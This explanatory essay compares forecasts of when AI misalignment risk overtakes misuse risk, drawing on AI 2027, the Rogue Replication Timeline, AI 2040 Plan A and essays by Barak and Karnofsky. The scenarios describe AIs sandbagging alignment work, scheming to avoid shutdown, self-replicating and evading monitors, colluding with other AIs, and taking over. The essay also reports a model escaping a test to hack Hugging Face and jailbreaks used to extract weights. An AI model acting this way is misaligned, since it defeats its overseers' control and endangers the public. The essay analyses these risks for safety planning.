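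In AI 2027, the first sign of misalignment risk appears in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The tests give no sign that it would want to do so.

*AI 2027* also scores its models on several abilities, on a scale where anything above about 2 is superhuman. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a story that branches off from *AI 2027*, gives Agent-2's scores in February 2027 as 1.9 for hacking, 1.6 for bioweapons and 1.1 for politics. Agent-2 is closer to superhuman at hacking than at bioweapons, which fits the order in which Amodei listed the two dangers in 2026. It is much weaker at politics, the skill that later models rely on to take over.

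AI 2027 attributes misalignment to how OpenBrain trains its models. The company first teaches them a written list of goals and rules, then trains them to succeed at long, difficult tasks. The second stage rewards results, but outside a few areas such as machine learning, nobody can distinguish an honest claim from a convincing one. A model therefore scores better if it slightly distorts the truth where people can't check. By the time OpenBrain has trained Agent-3, the system tries to do what looks good to the company. It flatters people and covers up evidence of failure, but it has no plan to undermine OpenBrain.

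Agent-4 has had far more of this training. Its goals are to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else. It deliberately does poor work on alignment research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. This evidence is all circumstantial, so the committee can disagree about what to do.

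Under the broad definition used by Shah and colleagues, even Agent-1 is sometimes misaligned, because it knowingly hides failures. Agent-4 is the first model whose misalignment could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

That date depends on an engineering guess that in March 2027 OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in text and start passing themselves long lists of numbers, which can carry over 1,000 times more information but can't be read by people. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the models that first automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and they say their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

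### The interval between the two risks

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is the first AI that could substantially help a terrorist. Agent-4, the first that deliberately works against its developer, arrives a little under two years later. Agent-4 is the far larger danger because it could lead to the permanent loss of human control, whereas Agent-1 could make an attack more likely to succeed.

Agent-3-mini, the cheaper version of Agent-3 that OpenBrain releases in July 2027, is a better match for Agent-4. OpenBrain had removed data on biological weapons from Agent-3's training. An outside tester collects such data from the internet, trains Agent-3-mini on it and finds that the model is alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes that if terrorists obtained the weights, the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Measured from July 2027, misuse leads misalignment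 by only two months. The lead is five months if misalignment counts as catastrophic only from December 2027, which AI 2027 describes as probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10x in June and 25x in August, so July and August together contain 35 to 50 months of algorithmic progress at the human pace. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half, growth in computing power, does not speed up, so the two months equal roughly a year and a half to two years of ordinary progress. Plotting the risks against capability instead of calendar time would therefore show a much wider gap.

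In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team puts less effort into the usual defences against misuse in April 2027 and concentrates on whether Agent-3 will develop misaligned goals. It does so because the company plans to keep Agent-3 in-house, where outsiders can't misuse it. Misuse becomes a serious concern again three months later, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. The team's priorities depend on who can use the model, so they are weak evidence of whether misalignment has become the larger risk for the world.

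### Why no terrorist attack happens

In the story, OpenBrain stays ahead of its competitors and controls access to its best models. It trains Agent-1 to refuse malicious requests before releasing it, and it keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for internal use. Agent-3-mini runs on the company's own servers and is extremely hard to jailbreak. Terrorists can send it requests, but they can't retrain it as the outside tester did.

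OpenBrain loses control of a model's weights once, in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2 using an insider's access to about 25 servers. Each server leaks roughly 4% of the model, and the theft takes less than two hours. But China wants the weights to speed up its own AI research and does not share them. OpenBrain then shuts down many of its fast internet connections, so that stealing the larger Agent-3 in the same way would take more than three months.

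The fast progress in AI 2027 also leaves terrorists little time to make a biological weapon. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, five months after Agent-3-mini is released. Someone who obtained a dangerous model in July would still have to grow and test a pathogen in a laboratory, and AI speeds up laboratory work less than it speeds up programming.

In the race ending, bioweapons are not used until mid-2030, when the AI releases a dozen of them in major cities. An AI that can make bioweapons can help a terrorist or, if it is misaligned, kill people who are in its way. A large part of the misalignment risk in *AI 2027* therefore comes from an ability that companies already test for as a misuse risk.

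The absence of earlier disasters also helps the AI take over. By late 2027, people remember that warnings about AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation did not come true, so they dismiss warnings about Agent-5 too. An earlier misuse disaster might have made them more careful.

The story also includes a risk of misuse by the powerful. In October 2027, the US government worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and may have different aims from the country's, and it takes partial control through a joint committee. Amodei counts seizures of power as misuse, so by his classification misuse risk is still rising in the autumn of 2027, when Agent-4 is scheming.

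### How the authors have changed their dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning it can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The authors have since added notes to the online version, reporting in July 2025 that they had moved their median back by a year and a half but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

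The dates have since moved closer again. The group now forecasts when AI will reach the level of an Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that both forecasters now thought the length of programming tasks AI can complete was doubling faster. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out after the group's next scenario, AI 2040, shortened the timelines slightly further.

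These changes affect the date of serious misalignment more than the date of the first misuse ability. Agent-4 appears six months after the superhuman coder. If a similar AI followed six months after an Automated Coder in mid-2028, serious misalignment would begin around the end of 2028. The date of the first misuse ability would stay at about 2025, when Anthropic introduced safeguards against that kind of help. The gap would therefore grow from just under two years to about three.

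That calculation assumes the story's takeoff speed, which is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower during 2027 than they describe, so the six months could be anything from about five weeks to two and a half years.

A single start date for misuse risk also hides much of the change, because the relevant abilities arrive over more than two years in *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Its median date for AI that can guide novices through making known bioweapons is late 2025, which agrees with *AI 2027*. AI that can help experts develop new ones follows in late 2026. AI that can guide novices through developing new ones comes only in early 2028, whereas the forecast's author thinks Agent-3 in *AI 2027* could probably do this in March 2027.

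### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, after a developer publishes the weights of an AI that can copy itself from server to server without human help. Companies built the first such AI about six months earlier. Some people run the published model with too few safeguards, and others deliberately release it with instructions, often giving it cryptocurrency to pay for its first servers.

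In this story, "rogue" means that an AI replicates itself and runs without human oversight, even if it still follows instructions from the person who released it. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue AIs.

| Main goal | Share | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | Mostly people and companies that provide starting funds and collect the profits, though some AIs keep everything to pay for more copies |
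| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States that want to hide their involvement |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Varied, including AIs that people have told to do whatever they want |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Curious or malicious people, jailbreaks, and AIs that became harmful while retraining themselves |

The 3,000 destructive AIs contact terrorist groups but can't yet help them much with weapons of mass destruction. They hack about as well as a human professional. Most of their attacks on power grids and water plants fail, but they also hit poorly defended targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations. Governments keep this group small by going after the most harmful AIs first, but they can't eliminate every rogue AI without shutting down most data centres.

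Early in 2027, China steals Agent-2, as it does in *AI 2027*, but the United States responds by letting Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks on its own. Some copies rent computing power from cloud companies. One of these companies, or a dishonest employee, notices the unusual workload, copies the model's weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people jailbreak copies of Agent-2 and persuade them to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and it soon replaces most of the older rogue AIs. The total number of rogue AIs reaches about a million by spring.

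A terrorist organisation starts a bioweapons project only after this, using a small group of Agent-2 copies. It plans to hold millions of people to ransom. Because its equipment is poor and laboratory work is difficult, it needs several months to develop a new pathogen, even with a very capable AI.

Uncontrolled AI spreads in the story months before the first serious attempt at catastrophic misuse, which seems to reverse the usual order, although most of these AIs are rogue because people set them loose. If a state uses an AI against its developer's wishes to attack another country's infrastructure, Shah and colleagues would call it misuse, however independently the AI then operates. An AI that loses its safeguards while retraining itself, and then turns on people, is closer to misalignment. AIs that belong to nobody and earn money only to make more copies are hard to classify, and the story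 doesn't give their number.

The two ways of counting put the crossover at different times. Misalignment would be the more widespread problem by November 2026 if every AI outside human control counted as misaligned, but misuse would remain well ahead in 2027 if the classification depended on who released the AI. Ngo's argument against the two categories fits this case because a terrorist group working with copies of Agent-2 is close to what Ngo calls a misaligned coalition.

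The timeline depends heavily on AIs being able to pay for their own computing power. Its author told a reader who expected larger effects that Agent-2 needs so much computing power that the AI population couldn't exceed a few million. The link from rogue AIs to terrorism is also uncertain. *AI and Biological Risk* suggests that terrorists may find it easier to retrain an ordinary, widely available model than to recruit a rogue one, in which case they wouldn't have to wait for rogue AIs to spread.

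Early trouble has the opposite political effect from early calm in *AI 2027*. Constant crises build support for international cooperation, and the threat from Agent-4 later pushes the United States and China to work together sooner. The world ends up divided into two balanced halves under superintelligent AI bound by a treaty. If this is realistic, misuse and weak rogue AIs could reduce the later risk of AI takeover by warning governments early.

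### The missing open-weight models

*AI 2027* mentions an open-weight model that at least matches Agent-0 in early 2026, but such models play no further part in the story. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that open-weight models were only about a year behind the best closed models and that their risks are much harder to contain. In the slowdown ending, a model in February 2028 can provide plans for "mirror life", an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open-weight models were still a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029.

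The critic made a similar point about misalignment. In *AI 2027*, the developers worry about losing control of their models in 2027. A year later, open-weight models would have the same abilities, and some owners would run them without safeguards or deliberately let them act independently. The critic asked why such AIs would be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028.

Kokotajlo replied that the open-weight models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to make a supervirus on their own, and that few groups would want to make one with their help. He said he would be much more concerned if shown, for example, ten groups that were eager to build such a virus and lacked only the expertise AI could provide. He therefore disagrees with Amodei more about how many people would use AI to kill on a large scale than about what AI can do.

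Kokotajlo replied that in later years AI would be advancing too fast for open-weight models to matter. A minor company might release an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working throughout the economy and the military. They would probably discover and stop a terrorist project, and would know how to limit the damage if an attack succeeded. He thought a year's lag "means irrelevance" during such rapid progress, but stressed that he was not confident. When the critic asked for evidence, he cited the takeoff speed he and his colleagues had forecast.

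The dates in *AI 2027* partly support Kokotajlo. If open-weight models lag by one year, an equivalent of Agent-3-mini would appear in July 2028, seven months after superintelligence. But an equivalent of Agent-1 would appear by late 2026, a year before superintelligence, and its users could remove its safeguards. For that year, his reply depends mostly on few people wanting to carry out an attack.

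His reply is also weaker if progress is slower. The critic pointed out that a deliberate slowdown could make a biological attack more likely, because people would wait longer for AI that could protect them. Even with fast progress, the protection comes from superintelligent AIs, and in the race ending those same AIs later kill nearly everyone.

### Buterin's argument from defensive technology

In an essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, questions the last step of the race ending, in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity with little difficulty. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but objects that only the leading AI becomes more powerful in it. He points out that the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030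 have no better protection from a virus than people have today.

Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected might reduce it by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Machines that continuously sequence genetic material in the environment could also detect an unknown virus before it infected everyone.

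Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. AI that finds software bugs could help developers fix them before release, and AI on people's own devices could warn them about manipulation. Defences that don't guarantee survival could still help, because a powerful AI might not attack if it expected even partial failure.

Kokotajlo agreed that defenders could defeat any particular method of attack if they had a friendly superintelligence and enough time. They don't have one in the race ending, where the leading AIs are all misaligned, companies have merged or failed, and a rival six months behind is probably too far back to help. OpenBrain's AI could also fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. People would find this hard to recognise as sabotage because they disagree about which projects matter most. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic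 if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, was less pessimistic. He argued that if it takes years to install physical defences and years for an AI to take over, a trustworthy AI six months behind could still be useful. OpenBrain could also ask human experts for their best defensive ideas and compare them with the AI's list, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. He doubted that the company would go to that much trouble.

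The exchange suggests that defensive technology would reduce misuse risk more reliably than misalignment risk. An air filter works equally well whoever releases the virus, so filters installed before superintelligence arrives would help against both. Defences that AI must later design or operate would still help against terrorists, but a misaligned AI could sabotage them. Relying mainly on these later defences would make misalignment the larger risk sooner, even though the world would be safer overall. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than it does in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room to build defences.

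## Scenarios in which the overtaking is delayed or never happens

In *AI 2027*, misalignment risk catches up with misuse risk within months because AI takes over AI research and nobody slows it down. The crossover would come later, or never, if governments held AI at a level people could control, if progress stalled, or if alignment improved faster than AI's power grew. Several writers have worked out these possibilities in detail, but they don't give separate probabilities for misuse and misalignment, so these conditions are inferences from their arguments.

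### A treaty that delays superintelligence

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a second long scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

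Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in an interview recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He ranked his five main concerns about superintelligence as loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and, last, misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. He was "mostly not so worried" about such misuse because defenders should have more money and better AI than attackers. He considered bioweapons a possible exception, since one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might do harm that is very hard to contain, however good the defenders' AI.

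He also said that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He gave no figure for misuse, but for misuse to be the more probable catastrophe, he would also have to think a terrorist disaster more likely than not, which doesn't fit his remarks. So in his view, without a deal, misalignment overtakes misuse, and probably soon. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he expects superintelligence not long after.

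The two risks would be closer if misuse included seizures of power, as it does for Amodei, because Kokotajlo put concentration of power second.

### Stopping at the level of human experts

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, describes how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts.

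Kokotajlo thinks people can control AI at that level, because human experts can still judge whether it is behaving correctly. In the scenario, AIs from several other companies watch everything each AI does. Testers train AIs to evade the monitoring so that developers can find and fix its weak points. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and the pause can continue if they haven't solved it by the planned date.

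The group has run about 100 war games, and around ten of them began with the two countries already interested in such a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that those ten went much better on average, but that not all went well. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without making companies publish their research. Alignment made little progress, a new US administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, developers solved alignment and the US president became a dictator.

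The games are weak evidence about the size of either risk. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the results partly reflect what players already believe. None of the outcomes Kokotajlo described was a terrorist catastrophe, but the standard game covers only about a year, which leaves little time to build a weapon.

The deal could also come too late. In the scenario it begins in 2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research. He acknowledges that a company might make the decisive breakthroughs while diplomats are still negotiating, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and AI would pass through the dangerous levels faster than without a deal. The plan therefore lets countries destroy the chips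 their rivals have added since signing.

### Misuse during the added decade

Kokotajlo called his answer to misuse "perhaps even less satisfying" than his answers to the other four problems. In that answer, companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They publish nearly everything about their training methods but keep the weights private, so terrorists can send requests to a model but can't undo its training. Governments also invest heavily in making society harder to attack. In *Introducing Plan A*, countries also confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all of them monitor, because someone could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a bioweapon or mirror life.

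Publishing the research makes it easier to supervise companies, but anyone with enough chips could use it to build a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The AI Futures Project's plan therefore relies on nobody else having enough chips. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the project's announcement objected that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, and a third pointed out that the plan includes significant efforts to slow that progress.

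Alexander accepts a version of the objection. AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may one day need only a university department's hardware. Once that happens, no treaty can stop people from training it in secret. Alexander thinks the plan has to achieve its aims before then, within a few decades at most. Misuse and misalignment risk would rise together at that point, because malicious people could build dangerous AI and careless people could build AI that nobody controls.

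Until then, misuse could well be the larger risk. Everyone in the world has access to the expert-level AIs, malicious people have a decade to misuse them, and Plan A's measures for stopping those people have had less work than its measures for controlling the AIs. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, but doesn't break it down by cause. Misalignment risk would stay below misuse risk if the agreement lasted, monitoring worked on expert-level AI, and nobody raised the limit before alignment was solved. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

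Alexander also comes close to describing a crossover in the opposite direction. He argues that the longer governments delay AI to work on alignment, the lower the risk from AI becomes, while the risk from everything AI could have prevented, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keeps growing. Eventually the two risks become equal, after which further delay does more harm than good. He guesses that this would take decades. This is not quite a comparison of misalignment with misuse, because some of these dangers have nothing to do with AI, but a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help would count as misuse.

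### Five scenarios and two variables

Misalignment risk might also stay low without a treaty if AI stopped improving. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers this case in one of five scenarios from the think tank's study *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, finished in April 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress and in whether one organisation dominates development or several compete. In the fast scenarios, AI automates AI research and soon becomes a fully autonomous, general-purpose agent, while in the gradual ones it levels off into narrower products. The think tank describes each scenario's position on these two scales as approximate.

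| Scenario | What happens | Yearly growth of the largest training run, before it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow products | 2.5x |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight | 3x |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident leads to a slowdown | 3.25x |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | 3.25x |
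| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | 3.5x |

Each scenario has two endings. To choose the scenarios, the researchers listed nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether powerful open-weight models exist and whether a reliable alignment method is available. They discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest.

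One of the Centre for Future Generations' reasons for discarding combinations implies that the crossover depends on AI automating AI research. Without that automation, the Centre says, AI is less likely to become highly capable and able to act on its own, so the relative risk from misalignment is lower. The Centre counts research as automated once AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 provides a similar speed-up in January 2027, eight months before an AI starts scheming against its developer, so reaching that speed-up would not by itself make misalignment the larger risk.

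The study defines large-scale misuse as misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage, or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. The researchers expect powerful open-weight models to make such misuse much more likely. They left out futures in which these models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The reason they give is that such futures were less useful for planning, not that they were improbable. They also chose not to say how likely any scenario is. Their plateau scenario therefore shows what would keep misalignment risk below misuse risk, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

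### The plateau and Decentralised Mayhem

In the plateau scenario, developers run out of high-quality text to train on. They try to keep improving their models with automatic graders, which score attempts at a task, but the models learn to exploit flaws in the graders. Agents become useful for accounting and programming but lose track of long tasks. Investment largely stops during an economic downturn. By late 2026 progress has mostly levelled off, and developers concentrate on smaller models that run on phones and laptops.

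Early in 2027, the company FrontierAI makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the ending "A bright winter", the result is only slightly better than before. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have good defences. AI never produces a novel bioweapon, partly because specialised biological models still can't accurately predict the effects of particular mutations. Misuse and misalignment both stay fairly small.

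In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt works and the new model can operate reliably for long periods. Four months later OmniAI, a company known for releasing its models' weights, has an open-weight model that rivals the new model. This lag is realistic, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months.

OmniAI knows its model can find obscure software flaws. It withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and designs the weights to resist retraining for harmful purposes. Volunteers soon write a replacement for the withheld software. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protection against retraining without making the model less capable, and uncensored versions spread online.

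Hackers then automate their attacks. The attacks are often shallow, but there are so many that they overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments. Disinformation spreads too. In 2028 attackers break into thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions in collateral damage by shutting down infected infrastructure. Governments in the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large models, but they can't recall the ones already online. By mid-2029 companies and governments have improved their defences, and people have got used to constant vigilance.

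In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, no AI becomes capable of takeover. FrontierAI's breakthrough speeds up AI research at first, but the cyberattacks and slower development of later models then sharply limit progress. The people who release and retrain the models cause the damage, and the models do what these people want. Misalignment risk stays below misuse risk because AI can carry out many small attacks but cannot improve itself quickly.

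Misuse clearly causes more harm than misalignment in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, but the difference might disappear if only the worst disasters were counted. The Centre gives no death toll or total cost for the attacks, and there may be no event of either kind that kills a million people.

It is also unclear whether the gap would last. From mid-2028, closed companies sell more powerful models for cyberdefence, and the researchers assume that training runs in 2029 grow faster than the earlier trend because defenders urgently need better AI. The story ends that year, but if those larger models eventually automated AI research, the wave of misuse that had delayed the crossover would also have helped cause it.

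In the scenario, progress had levelled off by November 2026, but this did not happen in reality. By then, Anthropic had declared, based on expected progress, that its threshold for automated research was met. A release like OmniAI's could still happen if progress were fast, but the most advanced models would then keep improving during the attacks, and there would be no reason to expect misalignment risk to stay low.

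### Barak's case that misalignment can shrink

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, is more optimistic about alignment, and his argument doesn't rely on a treaty or a plateau. In a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, he argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. It might follow the letter of an instruction but not its purpose, or ignore an obvious restriction in order to finish. By and large, it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

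Developers can use AI to monitor AI as long as the monitors don't collude with the model they are watching. If each monitor misses a dangerous action 30% of the time, three monitors with independent failures would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but three monitors colluding with the model would miss it every time. If misalignment is bounded, developers can also use a monitor that is more capable than the model it checks, instead of a weaker one that they trust more.

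Barak acknowledges that the essay neither defines bounded misalignment precisely nor proves that it describes today's models. His main evidence is that very capable models haven't visibly started scheming. He mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so it could clearly make and carry out long plans.

Barak predicts that misalignment will either grow or shrink because he treats AI development as a continuous process, in which a differential equation describes how fast the level of misalignment changes. The level would stay constant only if its rate of change were exactly zero, which he considers too great a coincidence. He thinks developers can make misalignment shrink with enough investment and careful execution, without new discoveries.

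This argument doesn't quite hold, because many differential equations lead to a steady level without any coincidence. Suppose new training methods add flaws at a constant rate a, and developers remove a fixed share b of the existing flaws in each period. Misalignment m then changes at the rate a − bm and settles at a/b. It could therefore persist at a moderate level, and whether that is dangerous would depend on how much power people give to AI.

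Misalignment risk may not fall even if AIs become less misaligned. Barak accepts that even bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, including AI research. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. This fits Barak's description, since the model seems to have been pursuing a high score on the task it was given. Kokotajlo, who has a similar concern about the incident, told 80,000 Hours that future AIs will have goals such as annual profits or winning a war, and that their failures will be correspondingly more ambitious. For misalignment risk to fall, developers would have to reduce AI's flaws faster than the stakes increase.

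### Whether scheming could stay hidden

Barak considers the objection that current models might already be scheming and colluding so well that nobody notices. If so, the lack of visible scheming in capable models would prove nothing, since a harmless model and a very good schemer would look the same. The monitoring he relies on would also fail when it was needed.

The Windows on Theory essay proposes using several methods to monitor models for scheming throughout training, during testing and after release. A model probably won't be a perfect schemer from the start, so developers have a better chance of catching its first clumsy attempts during training than of catching it once it is skilled. The essay acknowledges that tests for scheming are already difficult and will get harder as models become stronger and more aware of their situation.

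The answer is reasonable if models start scheming before they get good at hiding it, but less so if the abilities come first. A model could learn a lot about deception and computer security from ordinary training, acquire a harmful goal later, and hide it competently from the start. Kokotajlo similarly describes how an AI that understands its situation might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Barak believes that careful enough monitoring would reveal whether misalignment had stopped being bounded, but the objection is that even careful monitoring might not reveal this.

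### Time to prepare for misuse

On misuse, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least eventually. AI can find and fix bugs cheaply, and AI agents could watch a small hospital's network all day if it can't afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons. Because open models keep improving, he doesn't think companies can block dangerous information forever, so refusals only "buy time". He thinks society should use that time to detect new viruses earlier, develop vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

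He also thinks monitoring can deter people whom refusals would not deter. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose by asking an American model for help if the worst outcome is a refusal, but might not ask if the request could expose the whole operation.

Barak doesn't say which risk would be larger. If misalignment risk fell and society wasted the time gained through refusals, misuse would remain the larger risk. If society used that time well, both risks would fall, and misalignment risk would stay below misuse risk only if it fell far enough. Misalignment risk could therefore overtake misuse risk even as AI became better aligned, if society became very good at stopping terrorists.

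He guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one explains the disaster. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and construction of data centres slows. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government restricts new models to national security and the AI companies' own research, and outsiders learn how powerful these models are only because one or two misaligned ones act in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one country believes it has a temporary advantage and attacks first.

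Misuse and misalignment both contribute to this war, but a government starts it. If most of the danger comes from events like this, misalignment might never overtake misuse as a cause of catastrophe, and few disasters would have either as their main cause.

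## Nearcasting essays and estimates tied to capability levels

Scenario forecasts assign dates to events, but other writers ask how dangerous AI would be once it reached a particular level of ability, whenever that happens. Their work includes some of the most explicit published numerical estimates of misalignment risk, but no comparable estimates for misuse.

### Karnofsky's nearcasting method

In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, addressed the problem that many actions help under one theory of how AI will develop and do harm under another. For example, getting ahead of a reckless rival makes sense if what matters most is who builds advanced AI first, but it is a mistake if the main danger is the race itself. Karnofsky proposed assuming that transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives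 in a world much like today's, and then working out what people should do. He called this nearcasting, after nowcasting, which the website FiveThirtyEight used to estimate who would win an election held today, an easier task than predicting the real one.

A nearcast is a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ. It also focuses attention on the cases that leave the least time to prepare, because if transformative AI comes very soon, the world will look much as it does now. People who repeat the exercise periodically can see how their conclusions change, and Karnofsky thought such feedback was hard to get in this subject.

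He concedes that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most impressive human knowledge relies on observation and experiment. He expects any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects in hindsight. But he argues that the case against long-range forecasting isn't very strong, partly because earlier futurists didn't use methods such as giving probabilities. He also thinks some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, we can expect the world to warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

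A nearcast also skips most of the period in which AI is good enough to help a terrorist but not good enough to transform the economy. This weakness matters more for the crossover, because if misuse risk ever exceeds misalignment risk, it would do so during that period. The gap arises because Karnofsky assumes both that the world has changed little and that transformative AI is about a year away. Together these assumptions imply a very fast takeoff, and he says he doesn't expect the real transition to be quite that fast.

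### Where the series places each risk

Karnofsky's nearcast follows an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Magma trains its models on a wide range of tasks by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of. It can delay deployment for the sake of safety by 6 to 24 months before a competitor is likely to deploy something similar.

The first essay explains the method and doesn't address misuse. The second, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), places a major risk of misalignment at the very first transformative systems. Karnofsky assumes that training at Magma, the hypothetical AI company, would by default produce AIs that try to overpower humanity by force. If Magma punished bad behaviour whenever it saw it, and trusted its AIs once the behaviour stopped, it would in effect be teaching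 them to wait until they could win. Internet access alone might let such an AI exploit security holes, copy itself until it rivalled the human population in number, and recruit people to help.

Karnofsky describes two risks that Magma faces. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the risk that Magma holds back and a less careful company's AI causes one. Both are risks of misalignment. Karnofsky mentions misuse only in passing, when he suggests that Magma could build tools to watch for dangerous actions by misaligned AIs "or by AI-assisted humans". He calls the risk of misaligned AI serious but not inevitable. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, but he gives no range for misuse.

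In a later essay in the series, on what Magma should do with its systems once it has them, Karnofsky divides the future into phases. In the first, nobody has transformative AI that they can trust, and the priorities are alignment, security and deals with other developers. In the second, Magma has systems that are powerful and probably safe, and preventing people from misusing them becomes an important task. He says he can discuss misuse only briefly because people have explored it much less than alignment. One of his ideas is to train AIs not to help individuals design weapons that could threaten governments, but he notes that other people could probably undo this with further training.

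The third phase begins when people no longer need to worry much about a world run by misaligned AI. Karnofsky expects enormous problems even then. Some people and governments may use advanced technology to seize power, and several might make credible attempts to rule the world permanently. He later told a similar story on his blog, Cold Takes, in which misaligned AI ends up running the world or, if people are lucky enough to avoid that, other catastrophes may happen instead.

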